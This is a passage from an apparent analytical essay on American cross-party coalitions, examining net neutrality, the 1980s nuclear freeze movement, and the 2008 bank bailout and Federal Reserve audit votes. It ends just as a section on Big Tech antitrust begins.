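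The alliance lost conservative organizations. Gun Owners of America quit in 2010, before the first rules passed, saying the issue had become government control of the internet. The group had joined because it feared companies would block its message. With Democrats running the FCC, it worried more about the government.

### Republican voters and Republican legislators

Ordinary Republicans seem to have moved much less. In October 2014, a few weeks before Obama's statement, a University of Delaware poll found that 85 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats opposed letting internet providers charge websites for faster delivery. In December 2017, days before the repeal, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed registered voters after giving them a short briefing with arguments from both sides, and 75 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats opposed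 repeal. When the program repeated the survey the following April, 82 percent of Republicans were opposed. The next month, 47 of the 50 Republican senators who voted chose to let the repeal stand.

The Delaware and Maryland questions differ too much to show a trend, and both make it easy to agree. Judging by the NOMIS Foundation's report, party cues should have the least influence on a Republican who has just read a balanced briefing. Neither survey reproduced what voters hear in a campaign, where a senator they like calls the rules a government takeover. Support might well have dropped if the question had named Obama. Still, after three years of open conflict between the parties, a large majority of Republicans favored the rules once someone explained them, so most voters had not polarized along with their leaders, at least on the practices themselves.

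One likely reason is that few voters heard the cue about broadband classification. Because voters paid little attention, Republican senators could also vote against their own voters' opinion without much fear of losing a primary or general election over it.

### Money, utility regulation or Obama

The simplest rival explanation is heavy spending by telephone and cable companies. Their lobbying may help explain why 58 House Democrats voted against net neutrality in 2006, but the companies gave to both parties throughout, and Democrats still became unanimous in supporting it. Google and other large companies also paid for lobbyists on the other side, at least in the early years. Money could have kept Republicans opposed, but so could an ordinary conservative dislike of regulation, and the votes don't show how much each mattered.

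Conservatives had principled reasons to resist enforcing net neutrality through utility regulation, which potentially lets the government set prices. It worried Democrats too, and 74 House Democrats wrote to the FCC in 2010 to oppose it. In January 2015 two senior Republicans, Senator John Thune and Representative Fred Upton, drafted a bill that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes while denying the FCC the power to regulate internet providers as utilities. Most Democrats distrusted the offer because the bill would have stopped the agency from dealing with new abuses. By then the two parties' leaders largely agreed on what internet providers should not do, but they still disagreed sharply about who should have the power to stop them.

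The partisan split seems to predate utility regulation, though. No Republican voted for the 2010 rules, at the FCC or in the Senate a year later, even though those rules left broadband in the "information" category. Utility regulation seems more likely to have prevented a settlement than to have caused the split.

Obama's 2014 endorsement cannot have caused the House vote of 2006, the departure of Gun Owners of America or the party-line votes of 2010 and 2011, because it came after all of them. His earlier promise and his appointments to the FCC could have contributed to the events after 2008, and the 2014 endorsement probably made a deal like Thune and Upton's harder for Republicans to sell and for Democrats to accept. The 2006 alliance had brought conservative organizations to the cause, but not the Republican Party. Most plausibly, Republican legislators started out opposed because they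 disliked regulation, and a Democratic president then turned a lopsided disagreement into a nearly perfect party division.

### The 2025 ruling and the state laws

Since Congress never passed a net neutrality law, the federal rules depended on who held the White House and how much freedom judges gave the FCC to interpret existing law. For years judges gave it wide latitude. In 2005 the Supreme Court deferred to the agency's reading of an ambiguous law and let it treat cable broadband as an information service, and in 2016 an appeals court let it reverse that classification. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in June 2024, in a case about fishing boats. On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati interpreted the law itself, decided that broadband is an information service, and struck down the FCC's 2024 rules. In August 2025, Free Press and its allies decided not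 to appeal to the Supreme Court. A future Democratic FCC now can't restore the rules just by voting for them, and supporters would probably need Congress to act.

Some states have kept net neutrality protections that the federal government gave up. When the FCC repealed its rules in 2017, it also tried to preempt state ones. But an appeals court ruled in 2019 that an agency that disclaims the power to regulate broadband can't issue a blanket order forbidding states to do so. California's 2018 law bans blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes, and it survived an industry challenge in 2022. Oregon, Vermont, Colorado and Maine attach similar conditions to state contracts or subsidies. Congress could still override these laws.

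Washington State acted first, in early 2018, less than three months after the repeal. Its House passed a net neutrality law by 93 to 5, so at least 43 of its 48 Republicans voted for rules that almost every Republican in the US Senate voted against that May.

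## When one party adopts the cause: the nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze was an early-1980s proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It started out with better prospects than net neutrality. About 70 percent of Americans agreed with it, most of the country's large churches endorsed it, and a Republican senator helped introduce it in Congress. In 1984 the Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform, and by the late 1980s the campaign had faded from public view. It is harder to say whether it failed, because American nuclear policy changed in the meantime.

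### A demand written for moderates

Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, proposed the freeze to a meeting of antinuclear groups in December 1979. The main groups there already wanted the United States to halt nuclear weapons production by itself. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree to a halt if it also applied to the Soviet Union. She then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", in which she argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would preserve the balance and make deep cuts possible later. Four peace organizations published it in April 1980.

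The freeze called for a mutual halt, which answered an objection that had hurt earlier campaigns. In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist David Meyer writes that governments had found it fairly easy to turn back peace movements by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of a nuclear-armed enemy. A moderate could support the freeze without wanting the United States to disarm first. The halt also had to be verifiable, so nobody needed to trust Soviet promises. The demand was short enough to fit on a placard, which helped it spread, but it didn't specify how anyone would inspect a Soviet factory.

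Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa planned for the campaign to win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then middle-class voters, and to enter electoral politics only at the end, around 1984. Its leaders put the headquarters in St. Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups that had offered to house it. Local enthusiasts moved to elections sooner than planned. They put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, the month Ronald Reagan won the presidency, and it passed in 59 of 62 towns.

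### Who joined

Reagan's military plans brought in far more supporters than the freeze campaign could have recruited by itself. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) describes a 1981 budget proposal that would have raised annual defense spending from $162 billion to $343 billion in five years while cutting 83 social programs. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent by the end of 1982. Reagan had also publicly discussed the possibility of a limited nuclear war in Europe.

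In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze. On June 12, between 750,000 and a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political rally in American history up to then. That fall, voters approved it in nine of the ten states and all but three of the cities and counties that held referendums. About a third of the American electorate had a chance to vote on it. Five polls in 1983 found, on average, 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed, almost the same as the year before.

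The freeze's endorsers included the Catholic Church, the Methodists, the Lutherans and the AFL-CIO, the national federation of labor unions, which had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. Fundamentalist denominations did not endorse it, but Peterson cites a 1983 poll in which evangelical Christians supported the freeze by about three to one, the same margin as other Americans.

The freeze was only partly a left-right coalition. Pacifists and other longtime critics of the military led it, and no major conservative political organization appears among the endorsers Wittner names. Its best-known Republican, Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, had proposed a freeze in 1979 and introduced the 1982 resolution with Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts. But Hatfield was well to the left of most Republican senators, so their partnership was closer to ordinary bipartisanship than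 to a left-right alliance. The coalition's conservatives were mostly churchgoers who agreed with the peace movement about weapons and with Reagan about abortion and school prayer.

### What Congress did to the text

Opponents in Congress offered a different freeze and seldom argued for an arms race. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes a rival resolution by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner that called for a freeze at equal and much lower levels. Kennedy and Hatfield wanted the two countries to stop first and negotiate cuts afterward.

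The order of the freeze and the cuts mattered because talks about cuts could fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country has 10,000 warheads and plans to build 2,000 more during the talks. If the talks fail, each country still has 10,000 under the Kennedy-Hatfield plan, which stops building first. Under the rival plan, which lets both keep building until they agree on a lower number, each has 12,000. Legislators could vote for the rival plan and tell voters they supported a freeze without restricting Reagan's weapons program.

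| Date | Vote | For the freeze | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 26 | 9 |
| August 1982 | House, on replacing the freeze with a text Reagan supported | 202 | 204 |
| March 1983 | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 27 | 9 |
| May 1983 | House, on a weakened freeze | 278 | 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate, on setting the freeze aside | 40 | 58 |
| October 1984 | Senate, on setting the freeze aside | 42 | 55 |

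Seven Republicans supported the freeze in the first committee vote, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. Reagan's staff paid little attention until days before the full House voted in August, then contacted virtually every undecided member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The House replaced the freeze with a text by William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, which would have failed on a tie if one supporter had switched sides. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* (1982) summarizes Broomfield's text as urging an agreement that "freezes strategic nuclear forces at equal and substantially reduced levels".

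Reagan lost 26 supporters in the House, counting conservative Southern Democrats, in the midterm elections that November. When the committee voted again, four of its Republicans and all but one of its Democrats were in favor, according to Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended*. The drop from seven Republicans to four is too small to prove much. The division is clearer in the vote on a procedural motion to limit amendments, which 214 Democrats and no Republicans supported, while 160 Republicans and 34 Democrats voted against it. Speaker Thomas P. O'Neill, a Democrat, nevertheless insisted that the freeze was not a Democratic issue.

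The House debated the resolution for 42 hours over six days. At first its supporters defeated attempts to exempt Reagan's buildup from the freeze and to make the freeze optional, defeating one by only six votes. Then they lost, 221 to 203, on an amendment that would cancel the freeze if the two countries did not agree on reductions within "a reasonable, specified period of time", which negotiators would set.

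Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) lists many other concessions. The final text left submarines out of the freeze and let each country replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type. It also let the United States keep modernizing and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. It did not block new American missiles in Western Europe, and it was not binding on the president.

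House Republican leader Bob Michel declared that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" (quoted in Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*), while Democrats called the vote a victory. Mackay found that Illinois members divided by party with one clear exception, a Chicago Democrat who voted no. The division was less complete nationally, since the 278 votes in favor exceeded the number of Democrats in the House. The concessions probably made it easier for doubtful members of either party to vote yes.

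The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reports that the Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze aside that October and signaled support for Reagan's alternative, a "build-down". A year later Kennedy tried to attach the freeze to a bill raising the federal debt limit, and Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654* (1984) records a slightly narrower defeat. The freeze still had about 40 Senate votes when the movement outside Congress was already shrinking.

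### Dividing religious supporters

Peterson found in White House files from 1982 that Reagan's advisers treated the freeze mainly as a threat to his voters. Some of them wanted to win back religious supporters by talking about abortion instead. A memo from December 1982 called abortion a "public relations goldmine" that would divide the Catholic bishops over which issue mattered more to the church. Morton Blackwell, who handled the president's relations with outside groups, wanted him to stress the opposition to abortion he shared with Catholics. Republicans had just lost seven percent of the Catholic vote compared with 1980.

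An issue like abortion, unlike the party cues in the net neutrality case, can divide a coalition without changing anyone's mind about the policy itself. A Catholic who opposes both abortion and new missiles can't vote for both positions if one party opposes abortion and the other opposes the missiles. The White House only had to make abortion matter more in that choice.

By mid-1983 the tactic had not worked on its intended audience. The day before the House vote, the Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter calling for a halt to the arms race. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that they had rejected the administration's request to replace "halt" with "curb". One of Reagan's aides assumed that virtually all evangelicals would side with the president and suggested the television preacher Pat Robertson as a leader, but the 1983 poll showed he was wrong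 about evangelicals. Supporters of the freeze could also use the abortion issue. In Illinois, a challenger to Henry Hyde, one of the best-known opponents of abortion in the House, said Hyde was not truly "pro-life" because he opposed an immediate freeze. Hyde kept his seat and led the fight against the resolution in 1983.

Reagan also said foreign agents had helped start the movement. The FBI found that the Soviet Union did not control it, and the charge had no visible effect on the polls. Peterson thinks the charge raised some doubt anyway, because the campaign was a loose network with no single leader to answer the president.

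### Arms talks, missile defense and the 1984 election

Reagan had more success when he offered another way to reduce the danger. In April 1982, about a month after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution, he began saying publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war. He told people who protested against such a war, "I'm with you." In May he announced new talks on reducing long-range weapons, and in March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system in space that would shoot down Soviet missiles. Peterson argues that missile defense gave Reagan a clear counterproposal that caught the public's imagination. The talks, which Broomfield's text endorsed, also gave wavering legislators a reason to wait.

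The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform. Forsberg had planned roughly this entry into national politics, but it tied the freeze to the party's presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, who lost badly to Reagan, with Reagan winning about 59 percent of the vote. If 72 percent of voters still supported the freeze, as in the previous year's polls, the two groups add up to 131 percent, so at least 31 percent of voters belonged to both. That would be more than half of Reagan's voters. The overlap may have been smaller, since support for the freeze could have fallen by the election, but millions of people almost certainly agreed with the freeze and voted for the president who opposed it.

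News coverage had been falling since 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with an older antinuclear organization. The International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* reports that a disarmament rally in New York drew 60,000 people in 1988, compared with at least 750,000 at a similar rally in 1982. It attributes the campaign's decline to internal problems as well as Reagan's reelection.

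This fits the definition of partisan capture, though imperfectly. The Democrats took over the demand, their leaders managed it in Congress, and its prospects came to depend on a Democrat winning the White House. But there is no good evidence that Republican supporters left the coalition. Republican voters may have continued to agree with the freeze while caring more about other issues.

### Meyer's account of how institutions absorb a movement

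Meyer puts less weight on the parties. He argues that large antinuclear movements begin when experts and politicians disagree among themselves and the losing side turns to the public for help. Movements shrink when government seems able to manage the problem again, even if it hasn't solved it. Once a president has opened talks, marching again seems less urgent, and the people who only wanted more caution leave before those who wanted disarmament.

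Meyer argues in *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) that American government is especially good at absorbing dissent because it divides power among so many bodies. Newcomers can easily get a hearing somewhere, such as a town meeting or a congressional committee, without gaining control over policy. Meyer divides the process into marginalization, depoliticization and institutionalization. In the freeze, one can see marginalization in the fading influence of pacifists once senators took up the demand. Depoliticization would be the transfer of a moral argument about the arms race to negotiators who discussed ceilings and verification in Geneva. Institutionalization means that the movement's work becomes part of ordinary politics. In *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, Meyer and Laschever list five channels for it: individuals, ideas, laws, new government agencies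 and formal recognition as nongovernmental organizations.

Institutionalization and partisan capture can happen together, but they predict different things. If capture was the main cause, Republicans should have left the movement sooner than Democrats, around the time the Democratic Party adopted the freeze. If Meyer is right, supporters from both parties should have lost interest as the arms talks progressed. The steady polls of 1982 and 1983 suggest that Republicans did not leave early, and coverage was already falling before the Democrats wrote their platform. But the Soviet Union walked out of the Geneva talks in late 1983, so the government hardly seemed to be managing the problem well while the movement was losing strength. The evidence slightly favors Meyer's explanation for why the movement shrank, and capture for what happened to the demand in Congress.

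### The antiwar movement after 2008

The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan shows party loyalty more clearly, because its preferred party won. The political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas surveyed people at its protests and concluded that the movement yielded ground to the Democratic Party even though the party had not acted decisively on the movement's main demands (Heaney 2024, *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*).

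For example, a march of 10,000 people might include 6,000 Democrats who dislike both the war and the Republican president, and 4,000 people who oppose any president who continues the war. If a Democrat wins the next election and keeps the troops where they are, and two thirds of the Democrats then stay home, the next march will have 6,000 people, even though nobody has changed their mind about the war.

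Meyer could answer that these Democrats stayed home because they trusted the new president to deal with the war, which would be another case of institutionalization. That may be true, but they trusted him because of his party, not because of any large change in policy, whereas freeze supporters at least got arms talks. The antiwar movement was also mostly on the left from the start, so its decline shows how a party can draw its own supporters out of a movement, and is only indirect evidence of how it drives out the other side's supporters.

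Heaney's newer research suggests why antinuclear movements so often end up allied with the Democrats. He compared the two parties' platforms from 1944 to 2020 with the number of *New York Times* articles about antinuclear protest. The results are consistent with Democrats responding to protests, and with protesters responding to what Republicans do. Movements would naturally turn to the party that responds to them. The study can't establish cause and effect, and it relied on one newspaper and on Heaney's own reading of the platforms.

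Seeking one party's support probably hurts a movement more now than it did in the 1980s. Meyer thinks that winning over one party today will likely produce automatic opposition from the other, but notes that this was not always so. In 1982, seven Republican committee members voted for the freeze against a Republican president's wishes.

### Did the freeze fail?

The freeze movement failed to win what it demanded. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a mutual freeze under Reagan, American military spending kept rising, and NATO put its new missiles in Europe. Peterson adds that the movement had lost its force before the 1984 campaign and failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term.

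Wittner, a historian who supported the freeze, argues that it won most of what it wanted by other means. He says pressure from the movement led Reagan, who had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement, to look for a Soviet partner. In the fall of 1983 Reagan told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and met often with Western peace activists, became that partner. By the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and were reducing their arsenals.

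The evidence is good for the first part of this story. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration saw the movement as a threat to its weapons program and to the president's reelection. McFarlane ran a group of officials from several agencies to fight it. Five days after Reagan's April 1982 speech, William Clark, then the national security adviser, recommended in a memo that the White House emphasize the president's role as a peacemaker. The freeze very likely had something to do with the speeches and the new talks.

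The later treaties are much harder to credit to the movement. According to Peterson, Reagan had favored abolishing nuclear weapons since 1945, so his proposals to Gorbachev may have come from his own beliefs. Gorbachev had Soviet reasons to want an agreement, and most of the progress came when the American movement was weak. Meyer, whose position falls between Peterson's and Wittner's, thinks the movement pushed Reagan back toward arms control in the early 1980s, and that this later gave Gorbachev room to pursue his reforms. That seems more plausible than Wittner's view that protesters left Reagan little choice, though we can't know what would have happened without the freeze.

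Concessions of this kind can also leave the original problem in place. Meyer notes that after an earlier movement helped win the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests, the number of tests rose because the superpowers moved them underground.

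## A shared enemy without a shared remedy: bank bailouts and the Federal Reserve

Supporters of the nuclear freeze shared a proposal, but many left-right coalitions have little more than a common enemy. Their members may agree on what has gone wrong and who is responsible without agreeing on how the law should change.

People who share a grievance or target can hold a large protest without all wanting the same law. They can also defeat a bill, as in the weapons example, but they need more agreement than that to write one. Suppose the government proposes to rescue a large failing bank with $10 billion. One critic thinks regulators should have broken up the bank years ago, and another thinks the government should stay out of banking and let the bank go bankrupt. Both will oppose the rescue, but they will struggle to draft a law that prevents the next one. Critics of Big Tech have a similar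 problem, since some object to the companies' size and others to how they treat conservative speech.

### The House rejects the bank rescue

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and the government took over the insurer AIG. The Treasury asked Congress for up to $700 billion, mainly to buy mortgage-related assets that were weakening the banks. President George W. Bush and the leaders of both parties supported the plan. On September 29 the House rejected it by 228 to 205. Two thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats voted no, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008).

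Binder and Spindel (2008), in *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House*, found that within each party, the more conservative Republicans and the more liberal Democrats were more likely to vote against the bailout. They called it a classic ends-against-the-middle vote. Some of this opposition was organized across party lines, with Darrell Issa, a California Republican, and Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, rounding up No votes together, according to John Nichols's report on Common Dreams (2008).

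Their recruits had little else in common. Joe Baca, a California Democrat, complained that the bill guaranteed no new jobs or raises, while Thaddeus McCotter, a Michigan Republican, worried about economic freedom. Nichols, who was delighted with the result, conceded that few members of either group shared the other's objections.

Fear of voters also contributed to the bill's defeat. The election was five weeks away, the rescue was deeply unpopular, and most members in close races opposed it. Retiring Republicans supported it 18 to 4, according to The New Republic's *The Republicans Who Voted For It*. Some of the 228 members who voted no were therefore probably moderates worried about reelection rather than part of a left-right alliance.

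### What changed 58 votes

Four days later the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171. Good Authority's *Is that a $700 billion bazooka in your pocket?* (2008) counts 33 Democrats and 25 Republicans who switched from no to yes, though party leaders had needed only 12 switches.

In the meantime, the Senate had made the bill more attractive by adding as much as $150 billion in tax breaks and raising the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor. The stock market had also fallen almost 9 percent on the day of the first vote, and members reported that callers who had been angry about the bailout were now afraid for the economy. A third of the Democrats who switched belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus. Barack Obama, then the Democratic candidate for president, had reportedly lobbied many of the caucus's members.

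Money may also have helped. *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi 2008) compared members' votes with the contributions they had received from financial companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of contributions was associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of voting for the final bill. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi were cautious about this result because companies may give to legislators who already agree with them.

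In *The $700 Billion Bailout*, Ramírez used share prices to work out which companies expected to gain from each version of the bailout bill. Large banks' shares fell much further than the market after the first vote, but smaller banks' shares did not. The smaller banks' shares rose when the Senate added the deposit insurance they had lobbied for, and contributions from their trade association help explain which legislators switched their votes. Ramírez found only a limited role for ideology, but Mian and colleagues found that conservatives were less likely to support either version.

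None of the changes gave either wing what it wanted. The leaders won over members with individual benefits. The opponents had no bill of their own, so once the market had crashed, voting no looked like choosing to do nothing. Even so, 170 of the 228 opponents voted no again.

### A new president asks for the other half

The law released the money in two halves, and Congress could stop the second only if both chambers voted to block it. In January 2009 Bush requested the second half on behalf of President-elect Obama. Obama's economic adviser Larry Summers promised stricter oversight and help for homeowners facing foreclosure, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Congress Votes to Release Second Half of $700 Billion Bailout Bill*. The Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking the money. Most of the 42 were Republicans, but eight Democrats and Bernie Sanders joined them, as Roll Call's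 *Senate Approves Remaining $350 Billion in Bailout Funding* (2009) reports. The House then voted to block the money, but this had no effect without the Senate.

| House vote | Democrats for the bailout | Republicans for the bailout |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2008 | 140 of 235 | 65 of 198 |
| October 3, 2008 | 172 of 235 | 91 of 199 |
| January 22, 2009 | 151 of 250 | 4 of 175 |

Republican support fell from 46 percent to 2 percent in less than four months. The drop exaggerates how many Republicans had changed their minds, because the Senate had already decided the matter and they could vote against an unpopular program without affecting the outcome. The Washington Times (2009) also describes real anger in both parties over how the Treasury had spent the first half of the money.

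The Democrats' total doesn't show that most of the party's left wing had stopped opposing the bailout. In September the most liberal Democrats had been the likeliest to vote no. By January about 76 percent of the Congressional Progressive Caucus supported releasing the money, compared with 38 percent of the Blue Dogs, a group of conservative Democrats. These figures come from the blog Progress Pond, whose author favored the bailout. The liberals may have trusted Obama more than Bush or liked the promised help for homeowners.

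### An audit that both wings could write

The two wings did agree on one proposal, to audit the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Fed sets short-term interest rates and lends to banks in emergencies, and during the crisis it had lent enormous sums without naming the borrowers. A 1978 law let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examine the Fed's supervision of banks but not its interest-rate decisions or its dealings with foreign central banks.

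In November 2009 Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican from Texas, and Alan Grayson, a liberal Democrat from Florida, proposed lifting most of those limits. The House Financial Services Committee approved their amendment 43 to 26, against the wishes of its Democratic chairman, Barney Frank. Paul had long wanted to abolish the Fed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ron Paul wins a key battle in war to open Fed's books* (2009). Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that included unions and consumer groups, wanted to know which companies had received loans and on what terms. In *AFR Supports Auditing the Federal Reserve* (2009), it pointed out that the amendment excluded the minutes of policy meetings from the audit and delayed the release of information about individual market transactions.

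An audit appealed to both wings because it would produce information without committing anyone to a policy. Paul could hope it would show that the Fed was ruining the dollar, and Grayson that the Fed was doing favors for Wall Street. People have also wanted audits for opposite reasons at different times. In 1978 the Fed's vice chairman told Congress that many earlier supporters of GAO audits had mainly wanted lower interest rates. Paul thought the Fed was creating too much money, which usually implies wanting higher rates.

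The Senate was less willing. Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, threatened to filibuster any bill that exposed interest-rate decisions to an audit (Lanman and Vekshin, *Senator Vows to Block Removal of Fed’s Audit Shield*, Bloomberg). The White House, the Treasury and the Fed opposed Sanders's own audit proposal. Facing the prospect of no audit at all, he narrowed it to a single review of the Fed's emergency lending since December 2007, according to The Nation's *Senate Votes to Audit the Fed*. The Senate adopted the narrower version 96 to 0 on May 11, 2010.

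David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, thought Sanders had given up too much. He voted for the one-time audit but also offered the House's stronger language as a separate amendment. Sanders, six Democrats and 30 Republicans voted for that amendment, which failed 37 to 62, according to the First Amendment Coalition.

The requirement for a one-time audit became law that July as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform after the crisis. A year later, the GAO reported that emergency loans had exceeded $1 trillion at their peak and recommended tighter rules on conflicts of interest. Dodd-Frank also let the GAO review later emergency lending, but the agency still could not review interest-rate policy.

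### The proposal to cap the size of banks

Five days before the audit votes, the Senate had rejected a much more ambitious proposal by two Democrats, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware. It would have barred any bank from holding more than 10 percent of the country's deposits, according to Delaware Liberal (2010). It would also have limited a bank's other debts to 2 percent of national output, then roughly $300 billion, and required a 6 percent financial cushion against losses. Several of the largest banks would have had to shrink. Brown argued that the six biggest held assets equal to more than 63 percent of national output, according to *Wall Street Reform* (Calhoun, 2010).

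| Senate amendment, May 2010 | Democrats and independents in favor | Republicans in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap the size of banks | 30 | 3 | Lost 33–61 |
| Allow continuing audits of the Fed | 7 | 30 | Lost 37–62 |
| Audit the emergency loans once | All who voted | All who voted | Passed 96–0 |

The two stronger amendments attracted nearly opposite groups of senators. Conservatives who were furious about bailouts mostly didn't want the government to decide how large a bank could be, and most liberals didn't want Congress reviewing the Fed's interest-rate decisions. Only the mildest proposal won support from both sides. Few Republicans voted for Brown and Kaufman's amendment, but only about half of the Democratic caucus did, so the left had not persuaded its own party either.

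### Later audit bills

Paul's bill for a full audit finally reached the House floor in July 2012 and passed by 327 to 98. All but one of the Republicans who voted supported it, while Democrats split, with 89 for and 97 against. Broz (2014), in *The Federal Reserve's Coalition in Congress*, found that the most conservative Democrats were as much as 67 percentage points more likely to vote yes than the most liberal. The Senate's Democratic leaders kept the bill from a vote.

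Broz attributes the change to the Fed's policy at the time. Low interest rates tend to help people who need jobs, and high ones tend to protect savings from inflation. He collected 38 House proposals for wider audits, dating from 1973 onward, and found that sponsors came more from the left when the Fed was fighting inflation and more from the right when it was fighting unemployment. After 2008 the Fed was trying to create jobs, so liberals had a reason to defend it. If Broz is right, the left and right will regularly disagree about when to attack the Fed, even though both have distrusted it for decades.

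The House passed another version in 2014. In January 2016 the Senate voted 53 to 44 in favor of taking up a similar bill by Rand Paul, Ron Paul's son, short of the 60 votes needed. Sanders was one of two members of the Democratic caucus in favor. By then some individuals had kept up the demand, but few legislators on the left had.

### How far the coalition reached

The coalition may never have gone much beyond Paul, Grayson, Sanders and a few allies. According to a Brookings analysis published a week after the 2009 committee vote, roughly 150 House Democrats had sponsored Paul's audit bill, but Blue Dogs were more likely to sponsor it than liberals were, as were Democrats from districts where Obama had done less well. The majority for an audit therefore extended from the center to the far right and lacked much of the left.

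The alliance looks more genuine outside Congress. The signers of the *Coalition Letter to U.S. House* (2009) included the Green Party, Public Citizen and Common Cause on one side and FreedomWorks, Americans for Tax Reform and the Constitution Party on the other. In December 2009 the far-right John Birch Society joined Public Citizen and the progressive economist Dean Baker in asking senators to delay a vote on Fed chairman Ben Bernanke's second term, according to The Hill's *Coalition of groups on left and right want delay on Bernanke vote* (2009). Signing a letter takes little effort, but these groups did share a specific demand. On the morning of the committee vote, progressive economists and union leaders also circulated a letter that reportedly helped persuade Democrats to defy Frank.

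The objection is therefore wrong about the campaign, since groups on the left and right knowingly worked together for an audit. It is partly right about Congress, because the House majority they influenced leaned much further right than the coalition did.

### The Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street

The same anger over bailouts helped produce two mass movements, the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, took off in February 2009 after the television commentator Rick Santelli attacked Obama's plan to help homeowners with their mortgages. Occupy Wall Street began in September 2011, when protesters camped in a park in New York's financial district. Both movements believed that banks and politicians had looked after each other at everyone else's expense.

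The Tea Party and Occupy disagreed about who was to blame for the economic crisis and what to do about it. In an April 2010 poll by *The New York Times* and CBS News, nearly twice as many Tea Party supporters blamed Congress for the state of the economy as blamed Wall Street, and the great majority wanted a smaller government. Occupy's protesters mostly thought that banks and the rich had bought the government, and many wanted stricter regulation, higher taxes on the rich and relief for debtors. Mortgage relief, which liberals had wanted in the first bailout bill, was what had provoked Santelli's tirade.

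Occupy Wall Street's assembly in New York approved a long list of grievances, including the bailouts and executives' bonuses, but never agreed on a list of demands. This let anarchists and ordinary Democrats camp side by side, but it also left sympathetic Tea Party members with no bill to support.

Each movement drew closer to the party it already resembled. About two thirds of the Tea Party supporters in the 2010 poll usually or always voted Republican, so the party could easily absorb the movement. That May, Utah Republicans refused to renominate Senator Robert Bennett, who had voted for the bailout, and in November Tea Party candidates helped Republicans win the House. Many of those candidates then fought Dodd-Frank as government overreach. Police cleared Occupy's New York camp in November 2011, and many of its veterans later worked on Sanders's campaign for the 2016 Democratic presidential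 nomination.

### Glass-Steagall in both platforms

In 2016 the parties appeared to agree on a remedy. Republicans promised in their platform to reinstate the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, and Democrats promised an updated version. The act had separated ordinary banks, which take deposits, from investment banks, which trade and sell securities. Congress repealed most of that separation in 1999.

In 2013, Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat from Massachusetts, and John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, had introduced a bill with two colleagues to separate commercial and investment banks. They reintroduced it in April 2017. The next month Donald Trump's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told senators that the administration did not support the separation. The bill never reached the floor of either chamber. Party platforms aren't binding, and few voters were likely to punish a party for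 not acting on a sentence about banking law. In 2018 Congress instead loosened Dodd-Frank's rules for many banks, and 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus voted with the Republicans.

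## Bipartisan support without a floor vote: Big Tech antitrust

Critics of the largest technology companies got further than critics of the largest banks because they agreed on a remedy as well as a target. In early 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two antitrust bills, which aimed to protect competition from monopolies, by votes of 16 to 6 and 20 to 2. The sponsors of the better-known bill said they had the 60 votes they needed in the full Senate. The majority leader doubted it, and the Senate never voted on either bill.

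### From an investigation to two bills

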